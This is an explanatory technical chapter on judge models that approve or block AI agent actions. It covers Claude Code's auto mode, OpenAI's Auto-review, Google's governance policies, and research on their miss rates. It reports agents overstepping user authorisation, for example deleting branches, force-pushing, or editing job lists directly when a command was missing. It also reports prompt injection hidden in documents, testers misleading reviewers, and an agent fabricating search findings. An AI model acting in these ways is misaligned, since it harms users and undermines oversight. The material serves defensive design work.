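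## Using a second model as judge

No fixed rule can determine whom Maya means when she writes, "Send Hartley's statement to everyone who needs it." The application can instead send the proposed action to a judge model, a second language model that returns a verdict on whether the action should run. The verdict can be wrong, and a request like this one may have no agreed answer to compare it with. SQL queries are a good place to start measuring judges because there is an exact answer to whether a query stays within a user's permissions.

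### Judging SQL against permissions

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) takes the questions from Spider and BIRD and adds four roles to each database. One role can read everything, another only some tables, another only some columns of each table, and the last very little. A program then works out whether each question should be answered or refused for each role.

They compared three designs:

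- A single model receives the question, the table definitions and the permissions, and returns either a query or a refusal.
- One model writes the query without seeing the permissions, and a judge then compares the query with them.
- A single model does the whole job after extra training on permitted and refused questions.

The judge has to explain what the query does, list the tables and columns it uses, and then give a verdict. In one example, a user who was allowed to see employees' names and departments but not their salaries asked for average salaries. The single model wrote the query, but the judge refused it because it used the `salary` column.

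The main measure is the F1 score for refusals. It combines precision (P), the share of refusals that were correct, with recall (R), the share of forbidden requests that the system refused:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini, with and without worked examples in the prompt:

| Design | Examples | F1 on Spider | F1 on BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | no | 0.797 | 0.701 |
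| Writer and judge | no | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| Single model | yes | 0.832 | 0.780 |
| Writer and judge | yes | 0.775 | 0.720 |

Without examples, the judge helped on both Spider and BIRD, but on Spider about 14% of forbidden requests still got past it and about 11% of its refusals were wrong. Examples improved the single model but made the design with a judge worse than the single model. On Spider, more of its refusals were wrong, while on BIRD, its recall fell from 0.947 to 0.623, so many more forbidden requests got through. An employer who improves a judge's prompt on one database therefore can't assume the new prompt will work on another.

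Extra training had a similar limit. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on Spider scored 0.933 on new Spider questions, better than any design with a judge, but only 0.663 on BIRD.

Long policies made the judge less accurate too. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini with a judge had an F1 score of 0.904 when the permissions were about 2,700 characters long, but 0.690 when they were about 22,700. Nearly half the refusals under the long policies were wrong. Klisura and colleagues also report that 33% of forbidden queries got through under those policies, but this is hard to reconcile with their reported recall of 0.974, which implies that less than 3% did.

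A program supplied the correct answers for this test, and a similar program could have checked the queries. A validator applies every permission on a list, however long the list is. So where a validator can decide, a judge adds mostly cost and errors, and the judge's approval should never override the validator's refusal. A model can still explain the refusal to Maya or suggest a narrower query, which the validator then checks.

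### How auto mode judges what the user asked for

A validator can check whether Maya is allowed to send reports, but not whether "get the Hartley statement ready" was a request to send one. A judge can use the ordinary meaning of her words. The most closely studied example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a judge replaces the person who would approve each action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in this mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

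In auto mode, tools that only read files or search code run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also skip the check because developers can review them through version control. The judge model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

For each of these actions, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes two other parts of the conversation:

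- The agent's own prose, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly agreed to something.
- The results of tool calls, because a file or web page may contain a stranger's instructions.

Anthropic also tested the judge with other combinations of inputs. Adding the prose and the tool results made it less accurate on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. When given only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

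A judge that doesn't receive tool results can't trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the judge can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up.

The judge is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't permit deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to act. The instructions also include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company. Users can add their own rules and list the services they trust. By default, the judge trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working.

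The judge works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no with a single token and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
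| 52 real oversteps | dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces wrong refusals but increases misses. The 17% is about nine actions, too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic collected the 52 oversteps from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. The set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the judge to catch.

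In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence as consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewriting the judge's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. Maya's assistant could go wrong in the same way if she had approved Hartley's August statement and the judge treated that as permission to send September's.

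An agent can also hand part of a task to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions as if a user had written them. A judge that saw only this second conversation would treat those instructions as the user's authorisation. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over and reviews the second agent's actions before returning the results.

A user can ask for something they aren't allowed to do, so a judge can be right about the request and still approve an action that should be blocked. In tests for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it was in the user's own message. Maya's permissions therefore have to limit what a judge can approve, just as they limit a policy generated from her request.

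### Human reviewers compared with auto mode

Auto mode replaces manual approval by users who approve nearly everything. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they examine some requests much more closely than others.

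Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands:

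| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

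Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and a developer might read more carefully before changing a real database. Anthropic reports only how many dangerous commands each side caught. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, so the result should be read alongside the 0.4% of harmless calls blocked in March. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is judging whether the user has consented. None of this is likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but auto mode was compared with people clicking through routine prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

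Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence, because a model graded the harm and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex's Auto-review judges fewer actions than auto mode because the sandbox handles most of them first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the version OpenAI released in April. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user. At the time, this reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting.

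The reviewer gets more material than auto mode's judge. According to OpenAI, it typically receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact action awaiting approval. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks but rarely does. The reviewer can therefore see, for example, that an address came from a customer directory, but it also reads text that the agent or a stranger wrote. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a reviewer that gets less material, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's finding would hold for Codex.

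Out of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI reports that, in a sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had themselves approved. The reviewer therefore rarely interrupts the work, but some of its approvals may have been wrong, because users who click through their prompts would have approved some bad requests too.

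For dangerous actions, OpenAI used other tests, including synthetic cases because such actions are rare in its own traffic:

| Test | Share the reviewer caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, in three categories | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, in all categories | 90.2% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

The three categories are running a stranger's code, extracting secrets and uploading data elsewhere. The wider figure also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the misses are disagreements about which actions are serious enough to block. MonitoringBench counted the reviewer as successful if it rejected any one action in a longer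 sequence, which is easier than catching each dangerous action.

Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these rates can't be compared directly because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They don't expect such a system to offer guarantees, and they warn that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

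Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from a company called Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, it ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on both products:

| | Attacks that succeeded with permission checks off | Attacks that succeeded with the judge on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The Claude models hardly ever followed the injected instructions, even with no checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The result therefore compares the acting models more than the judges. Codex's improvement isn't due to Auto-review alone, because turning off its checks also removes the sandbox. The browser connection Trajectory Labs built for the test left out each company's built-in browser safeguards. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, and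 Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google Cloud offers a judge for agents that companies build themselves. Its semantic governance policies apply to each tool call as follows:

1. The agent sends its conversation to a language model through Agent Gateway, along with a token that identifies the agent.
2. The model proposes a tool call, and the gateway intercepts the reply.
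3. The gateway looks up the rules for that agent and passes them to the judge with the proposed call and the chat history.
4. If the judge allows the call, the reply goes on to the agent. Otherwise, the agent receives a denial message with a reason in place of the call.

The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with rules the company has written in plain English. An administrator can turn off the first check.

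Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* gives the example of a finance team whose one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at `example.com`. The judge allows an email to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor. When the agent reads a document with hidden text about deleting draft files, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

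Plain-language rules are useful for cases like the investor's email. Somebody has to read the message to know whether it contains unreleased results, because the tool's arguments don't include a field for that. Another of Google's examples, a rule that refunds must be $80 or less, doesn't need a judge because a Cedar rule can enforce it exactly.

Google doesn't translate the plain-English rules into a policy language, so an administrator can't use a tool like Cedar's to search them for conflicts. The judge must also be given the facts a rule depends on. The finance team's rule depends on when the company will release its results, and Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat advises putting such dates in the agent's instructions.

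Google says that these policies apply on top of ordinary access controls. The judge can therefore only refuse calls that would otherwise have run. In Codex, a mistaken approval is more dangerous because it lets a command run outside the sandbox. Maya's employer would do better to use Google's arrangement, so that the judge can't extend her permissions.

The feature was still in Preview, Google's stage before general release, when Help Net Security reported on it. Google's documentation describes the judge's inputs in detail but gives no error rates. Sehrawat says verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period in which the system records them without blocking anything. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed replies, so companies must turn off streaming for any agent that relies on the check.

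### A stress test of auto mode

Independent researchers found a much higher miss rate for auto mode than Anthropic did. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Some requests were precise and others vague. The items the user could change were always beside similar ones the agent had to leave alone. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered the user's own job but not a colleague's job with the same ticket number.

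The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them:

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the judge considered | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it didn't consider | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

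Part of the gap arises because auto mode doesn't judge file edits in the project folder. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files there, and the agent edited those lists directly when it couldn't find the usual command. Many project folders contain only code, but the exemption is risky for some that contain settings that control live systems.

The miss rate is still 70.3% without the file edits, so most of the gap has another cause. Ji and colleagues attribute it to the choice of cases. Anthropic used oversteps that somebody had noticed in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so the judge had to know which job or file belonged to whom. That information was usually in the tool results, which auto mode withholds from the judge.

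The judge seems to have responded to how broad a command looked. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, though the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. The judge was also stricter for targets in live systems, but not much more accurate. It missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions there, compared with 88.1% elsewhere, while wrong refusals rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

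The 81% miss rate is uncertain. Claude Opus decided which actions were unauthorised, using a fixed list of permitted targets for each request. A person who relabelled 50 of the actions agreed with Claude Opus on 44, and reversing the other six labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. The test covered one agent in simulated systems in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the judge since then.

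The rate that Maya's employer should expect depends on how often her requests involve records that are easy to confuse, so it should expect neither 17% nor 81%. Customer statements are a difficult case because 4417 and 4418 look equally plausible to a judge. The application should therefore check who owns the statement before it consults a judge.

### Choosing what the judge receives

The judge for Maya's assistant needs her request and the exact call. Whether it should get anything else depends on who could have written the material:

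| Input | What it helps the judge decide | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's messages | What she asked for | Her wording may be vague |
| The exact call | What the assistant wants to do | A script's name may not reveal its effects |
| The agent's explanation | Why it chose this call | It may defend a mistake |
| Tool results | Where an address or number came from | They may contain a stranger's instructions |
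| Facts that the application looks up | Who owns a record | The records may be out of date |
| The effects of a trial run | Which files a script changes | The real run may differ |

When the application withholds tool results from the judge, it can look up facts to replace some of the missing information. For Maya, it could tell the judge in one line that `j.cole@hartley.example` isn't in the customer directory, without revealing the email that contained the address.

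Anthropic has moved auto mode in this direction. The judge now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. For some code, the system also checks whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Across all the test attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

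For scripts, the judge can look at what happens in a trial run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. Each project defines `clean` for itself, so the command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. A judge that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

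The Caper system saves a copy of the working environment, then runs the command with the network disconnected. It gives the judge a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper against six other systems. On tasks that hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked 1.0% of harmless versions of these tasks, which had the same request and command. Giving the judge predicted effects also reduced harm, but only observed effects also reduced wrong refusals. The comparison included auto mode with an OpenAI model as its judge, so its result may not match that of Anthropic's own version.

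A report like Caper's would show the judge that Maya's upload script had read a payroll file and tried to connect to an unfamiliar address. As in any dry run, though, a script that needs a real reply from the site would stop early.

### Verdicts that vary

A judge may give different answers to the same question, particularly if the question is vague. For *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), Claude labelled 128 test scenarios twice. The two sets of labels agreed on what the user had authorised in all 128 scenarios, but agreed on which actions were harmful in only 104. Each scenario included a list of permitted actions, so Claude had something definite to check authorisation against. Maya's employer could therefore ask the judge, "Did the user ask to send this statement to this address?" instead of "Is this action safe?"

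Two models can also disagree when given the same instructions. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested one checking procedure with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 blocked 86 of the 91 actions that were permissible according to the reference labels, while Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 31. All 91 involved a conflict between a user's prohibition and the instructions in a skill, which is a reusable package of directions for an agent. Such disagreement is partly due to the policy, and an administrator can reduce it by stating which source takes priority.

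Some judges' verdicts depend little on permissions, even when the prompt includes them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested three models on 24 pairs of cases, each pair with the same operation but different authorisation. The models got both cases right in 4, 23 and 20 pairs. An employer comparing judges could run the same test on Maya's data by giving each judge the same salary query twice, once from an analyst and once from the payroll manager.

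Asking a judge several times and refusing if any answer is "no" would catch some dangerous actions that a single answer misses. It would also block legitimate actions more often. If the judge misreads the request the same way every time, repetition won't help.

### Errors shared with the acting model

A judge adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a file to "the team", and the agent includes a contractor who left last month. A judge with similar training may interpret the request the same way. If the agent made this mistake in 5% of requests and the judge independently missed 17% of those mistakes, the wrong person would receive the file in about 0.85% of requests. If the two models share the misreading, the rate could be close to 5%.

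Some tests account for this better than others. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from actions its own agents had attempted, so it includes the effect of any shared errors. The August experiment used planted commands, and OpenAI's figures for overeager actions came from synthetic cases. A judge may find those easier because they don't come from a misreading it would make itself. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had named as auto mode's judge. That may have contributed to the high miss rate, but the test can't separate its effect from that of withholding tool results.

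Choosing a judge from another company might reduce the overlap, but the judge's own ability matters as well. When Klisura and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 check the SQL for Spider, its F1 score was 0.852 on queries from GPT-4o-mini and 0.849 on its own. A Llama model scored 0.675 on queries from GPT-4o-mini and 0.656 on its own. The choice of judge made far more difference than whether the same model had written the query. Checking SQL against a list leaves little room for interpretation, though, so shared errors could matter more when the judge has to decide what Maya meant.

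### Cost and delay

Each verdict takes another model call, and the action waits for it. Auto mode shortens the wait by answering with one token in most cases. In Anthropic's March test, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and only those went to the slower stage. That stage uses nearly the same prompt, so the system can reuse most of the earlier processing. Codex saves more by letting the sandbox handle routine work. In OpenAI's sample, only 7.2% of actions needed a reviewer.

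Making the judge faster may make it less accurate. When Klisura and colleagues told the judge not to reason step by step, its F1 score on Spider fell from 0.877 to 0.798. Caper's delay also includes the time the command takes to run, although an approved command doesn't have to run again.

The company that runs the assistant usually pays for the judge. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for auto mode's extra tokens. Google logs how many tokens its judge uses each turn so that companies can budget for them.

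Maya's employer can avoid most of the cost and delay of a judge by using it only for actions that need it. A query for north sales totals needs only the validator and the database's permissions. An irreversible action, such as an email to a customer, can wait a few seconds for a verdict.

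## Ordering the checks and handling a refusal

An email to a customer may have to pass fixed rules, a judge and the mail server's own permissions. The application should apply them in that order and send the email only if all of them allow it. For any action a:

run(a) ⇔ V(a) ∧ J(a) ∧ R(a)

V is the verdict of the fixed rules, J is the judge's verdict, and R is the verdict of the resource that carries out the action, such as the database or mail server. J counts as true for routine actions that don't need a judge. The order of the checks doesn't change which actions run, but it changes how long they take and how many the judge has to read.

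### Exact checks first

Fixed rules go first because they are fast and their refusals are final. *aiAuthZ* (2026) measured 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds per decision at a gateway, including two database writes. Poor engineering can lose most of that speed. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a decision took a median of 53 milliseconds on a cloud server, not counting the network, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine because running a separate Python process added overhead.

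Judge models are slower. The fastest of five in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) took about 0.49 seconds. The judge in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) added 1.57 seconds per step to the agent's 3.75 seconds. But it also returned a reason and, when necessary, a question for the user.

The resource's own permissions come last because the resource is where the action takes effect.

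The system needs a way to decide which actions can skip the judge. Surapani and colleagues propose a fast path for calls the system has already verified as safe and a slow path for new or risky ones. They warn that an attacker could flood the slow path with borderline calls. *Governance Architecture* suggests a small text-classification model as a first filter for low-risk calls, but in the paper's tests that model stopped only 8% to 10% of malicious calls and took over 200 milliseconds. A fixed list of tools that only read permitted data would be faster and more predictable.

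An early "allow" must not accidentally skip later checks. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents evaluates each call in six steps: the developer's hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and a callback function. An allow rule can approve a call before the callback runs, so a permission check in the callback might never run. The TypeScript version prints a warning when it detects that this could happen.

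### When two checks disagree

A judge may refuse a request that the rules allow, but it may not override a refusal under the rules, because the data's owner wrote them and the judge's verdict can depend on how Maya phrased her request.

Claude Code follows the second half of this principle. It applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and Anthropic notes that a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. Auto mode's judge runs after the deny rules and can't reverse them. *Agentao* (2026) describes a similar order for another agent system. Its hard safety checks come before ordinary rules, and its broad allow rules don't override limits set for one task.

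Companies can also write plain-English rules for auto mode's judge, but a developer's personal "allow" entry in these rules can override one of the company's ordinary "deny" entries. Anthropic therefore advises companies to put absolute prohibitions in centrally managed deny rules, which nobody can override.

By default, a narrow allow rule in Claude Code approves a shell command before the judge checks it, so the judge cannot block it. A setting can send every shell command to the judge instead, but this adds delay. In Maya's system, an "allow" from the fixed rules should only mean that the action can go on to the next check.

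Maya may sometimes have a good reason to need data that her role doesn't allow her to access. Whoever is responsible for the payroll data can grant access, but the grant should change the rules rather than bypass the check. For example, the payroll manager could sign in and approve one query on the north team's salaries, to be run within the next hour. The application would add a temporary rule, and the validator would check the query again. The database would still refuse the query unless it had a matching temporary grant. A chat message claiming that the payroll manager agreed should have no effect.

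### One request through every layer

Maya types, "Send the northern team's results and pay to the regional manager." The model starts with this query:

```sql
SELECT s.emp_id, SUM(s.amount) AS total, e.salary
FROM sales AS s
JOIN employees AS e ON e.emp_id = s.emp_id
WHERE s.region = 'north'
GROUP BY s.emp_id, e.salary;
```

The request leads to two actions, a query and an email, and each goes through the layers separately:

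| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Identity | The session token identifies Maya as a north analyst |
| SQL rules | The validator refuses the query because it reads `salary` |
| Repair | The application returns the reason, and the model writes a query for sales totals only |
| SQL rules again | The validator allows the new query |
| Database | Using Maya's permissions, the database returns only north totals |
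| Tool-call rules | The address matches the regional manager's entry in the staff directory, and the file contains only those totals |
| Judge | The judge confirms that Maya asked to send the results to this person |
| Confirmation | The application tells Maya that the file leaves out pay and asks whether to send it |
| Mail server | The server accepts the message from Maya's account |

The query is a routine read, so it skips the judge. The email needs Maya's confirmation because the file is missing something she asked for.

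The regional manager may well be allowed to see the team's pay, but that doesn't let Maya's assistant read it. The manager can request the figures under their own account.

### Which check catches which fault

The table below applies when the rules are correct, the database enforces Maya's permissions on rows as well as columns, and the tool-call rules check who owns a record and where each address came from.

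| Fault | SQL rules | Tool-call rules | Judge | Resource's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden column, such as `salary` | catches | cannot catch | may catch | catches |
| Wrong rows, such as sales in the south | catches | cannot catch | may catch | catches |
| Another customer's statement | cannot catch | catches | may catch | cannot catch |
| Unrequested deletion of a report that Maya may delete | cannot catch | may catch | may catch | cannot catch |
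| Recipient taken from a stranger's email | cannot catch | catches | may catch | cannot catch |
| Inference over many permitted queries | may catch | cannot catch | may catch | cannot catch |

The judge may catch any fault in the table, but not reliably. Tool-call rules catch the deletion only if the application has limited the tools for this request. SQL rules catch inference only if the application keeps a query history, and even then they will miss some combinations of queries.

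A query can also return the wrong rows without breaking any permission rule. If Maya asks for September's sales and the query returns August's, it still passes the permission checks, and only the judge or Maya might catch the error.

### What can follow a refusal

The application can respond to a refusal in several ways:

- Stop, if no permitted version of the action would help.
- Rewrite the action by a fixed rule, such as adding a filter for the north, and tell Maya about the change.
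- Return a reason to the model so that it can propose something else.
- Ask Maya, if she can supply a missing fact or make the choice herself.
- Ask someone with authority, if Maya lacks permission but has a legitimate need.

The Cedar demonstration on HackerNoon returns each denial to the agent as a structured result with a reason and, where appropriate, a hint about what the policy might allow. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared denials with and without reasons across five models. Giving reasons mainly reduced pointless retries, with blocked calls falling from 983 to 719. The agents met the missing requirement and successfully repeated the call for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

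The wording of a refusal also matters. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents whose search tool refused to return results. Two of the agents reported that they had no answer 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after an explicit instruction. An empty list of results had the same effect as a bare refusal. Another agent, Search-R1, almost never reported that it had no answer, and in 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a finding it had never received. The application should therefore tell Maya about a refusal directly instead of relying on the model to mention it.

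The application should also decide when to ask Maya for permission. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models behaved correctly in about 90% of cases when they already had permission, but in only 65% to 80% when they needed to ask for it, depending on how strictly the benchmark scored their questions. When permission was denied, no model took the denied action in 268 trials. A judge that can only allow or deny could deny when uncertain, as the prompt published by Li and colleagues instructs. The application could then respond to the denial by asking Maya.

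### Guiding the agent to the missing step

Some refusals come too late because the agent skipped a step earlier in the conversation. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into a graph of steps. Each time the user sends a message, a second model finds the first incomplete step and prompts the agent to do it. For an overdue phone bill, the agent has to check that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment and confirm that the bill is paid.

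Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. A task counted as a success only if the agent got it right in all four runs. Average success with GPT-5.4 rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from the phone company, whose policy has many ordered steps. Success there rose from 19% to 61%, while a guard that checked only calls that change data reached 20%. The retailer's gain was under two percentage points and wasn't statistically significant.

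The guidance made each task take more than five times as long. It also can't replace refusals. On airline tasks where the agent had to refuse a change, the simpler guard succeeded every time, while PolicyGuide succeeded 92% of the time. For Maya's short requests, a plain reason for the refusal is probably enough.

### What an error message can reveal

Explaining why a query was refused can reveal the existence of data that Maya isn't allowed to see. Suppose the company has a table called `redundancies_2027` that only directors may see. If a query for that table returns "permission denied" and a query for an invented table returns "no such table", Maya can work out that the redundancies table exists.

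The validator should return the same message in both cases, such as "no table of that name is available to you", and record the true reason in the log. It can still name `salary` in a refusal if the company doesn't mind staff knowing that the database holds salaries.

The application shouldn't pass the database's error messages to the model. Some databases suggest a similar column name when a query contains a misspelling, and a conversion error may quote the value that the database couldn't convert.

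### Checking every repair afresh

A model that removes `salary` from a query may also drop the filter that limits results to the north. The application should therefore rerun every check on a repaired action, including those the first version passed.

PolicyGuide is less strict. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each user message, then lets later changes through until the next message so that the agent can recover. When Kang and colleagues forced blocked calls to repeat up to ten times in a simulated environment, all 182 repeats ran. They describe the gate as advisory and say that an agent could get around it by ignoring the guidance.

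The application can save some work without skipping the check. The policy engine in *MetaPermit* (2026) evaluates each call separately and reuses a model's earlier assessment only when the whole authorisation request is identical.

### Limiting the number of attempts

Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Auto mode's judge missed 17% of real oversteps in Anthropic's March test. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be:

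1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43, or 43%

Real attempts aren't independent. A judge that refuses an action once will often refuse it again for the same reason, which keeps the chance closer to 17%. An agent that rewords its next attempt to address that reason could raise the chance above 43%.

Some agents repeat calls that have failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gave small models four possible actions and measured how likely they were to choose one that would fail. The average probability rose from 0.06 before the models saw the failure to 0.54 afterward. These calls failed rather than being refused, but the result suggests that some retries after a refusal would also waste time.

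Coding agents limit attempts as follows:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Longer limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens next | Claude Code asks the user to approve actions | Codex stops the current turn |

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. In a non-interactive run, nobody can approve it, so the action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. In Auto-review, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so the longer limit catches agents that mix refused requests with acceptable ones.

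A limit of 20 is high for irreversible actions. If each attempt independently has a 17% chance of succeeding, at least one of 20 will succeed about 98% of the time. Maya's employer could allow a single retry for an email and count all attempts to reach the same recipient together, even if the wording differs.

Limiting retries saves time and makes it harder to guess the names of hidden tables, even though repeating a rejected query doesn't make a validator more likely to accept it.

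A missing verdict is different from a refusal. Claude Code blocks an action if the judge returns no usable verdict. OpenAI's Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The application should still wait for a valid "allow" before running anything.

### An approval a person can judge

An approval request should show what the person needs to decide. For Maya's email, it could look like this:

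```
Send this report?

To:       Ines Holm, regional manager, north
          i.holm@example.com
File:     north-results.xlsx
          14 employee numbers and their sales totals
Left out: pay (you don't have access)
Effect:   you can't recall this email

Covers this email only. Expires at 10:15.
```

The application should write this from the action that passed the checks, not from the model's description of it. It should also bind Maya's approval to that exact action with a hash and an expiry time, as it does for its own decisions.

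Codex lets a user pick a denied action from a list and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

Auto mode also accepts typed approvals, but they have to be specific. To let the agent overwrite a code branch's history, the user has to name the branch, not just type "You can force-push." The approval normally covers one action. Claude Code's permission prompts offer to save an approval only when they can show everything the saved rule would allow.

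### What to log

An investigator should be able to tell from the log why each action ran or didn't run. Each entry needs:

- Maya's ID, the agent's ID and the request
- the exact action, including any file's hash
- each check's verdict, with the rule and policy version or the judge model and its reason
- whether a missing verdict came from a timeout or another error
- a link to earlier attempts and the changes between them
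- who approved the action, what the approval request showed and when it expired
- the delay each check added and whether the action ran successfully.

The software has to make this information available. Agentao passes permission decisions to the surrounding application as events. When auto mode denies an action, Claude Code can run a company's own program and give it the exact input.

Trębacz and colleagues track rejection rates, added delay, user overrides and the commands that Auto-review flags most often. Frequent overrides may mean that the reviewer is too strict or that users approve too easily.

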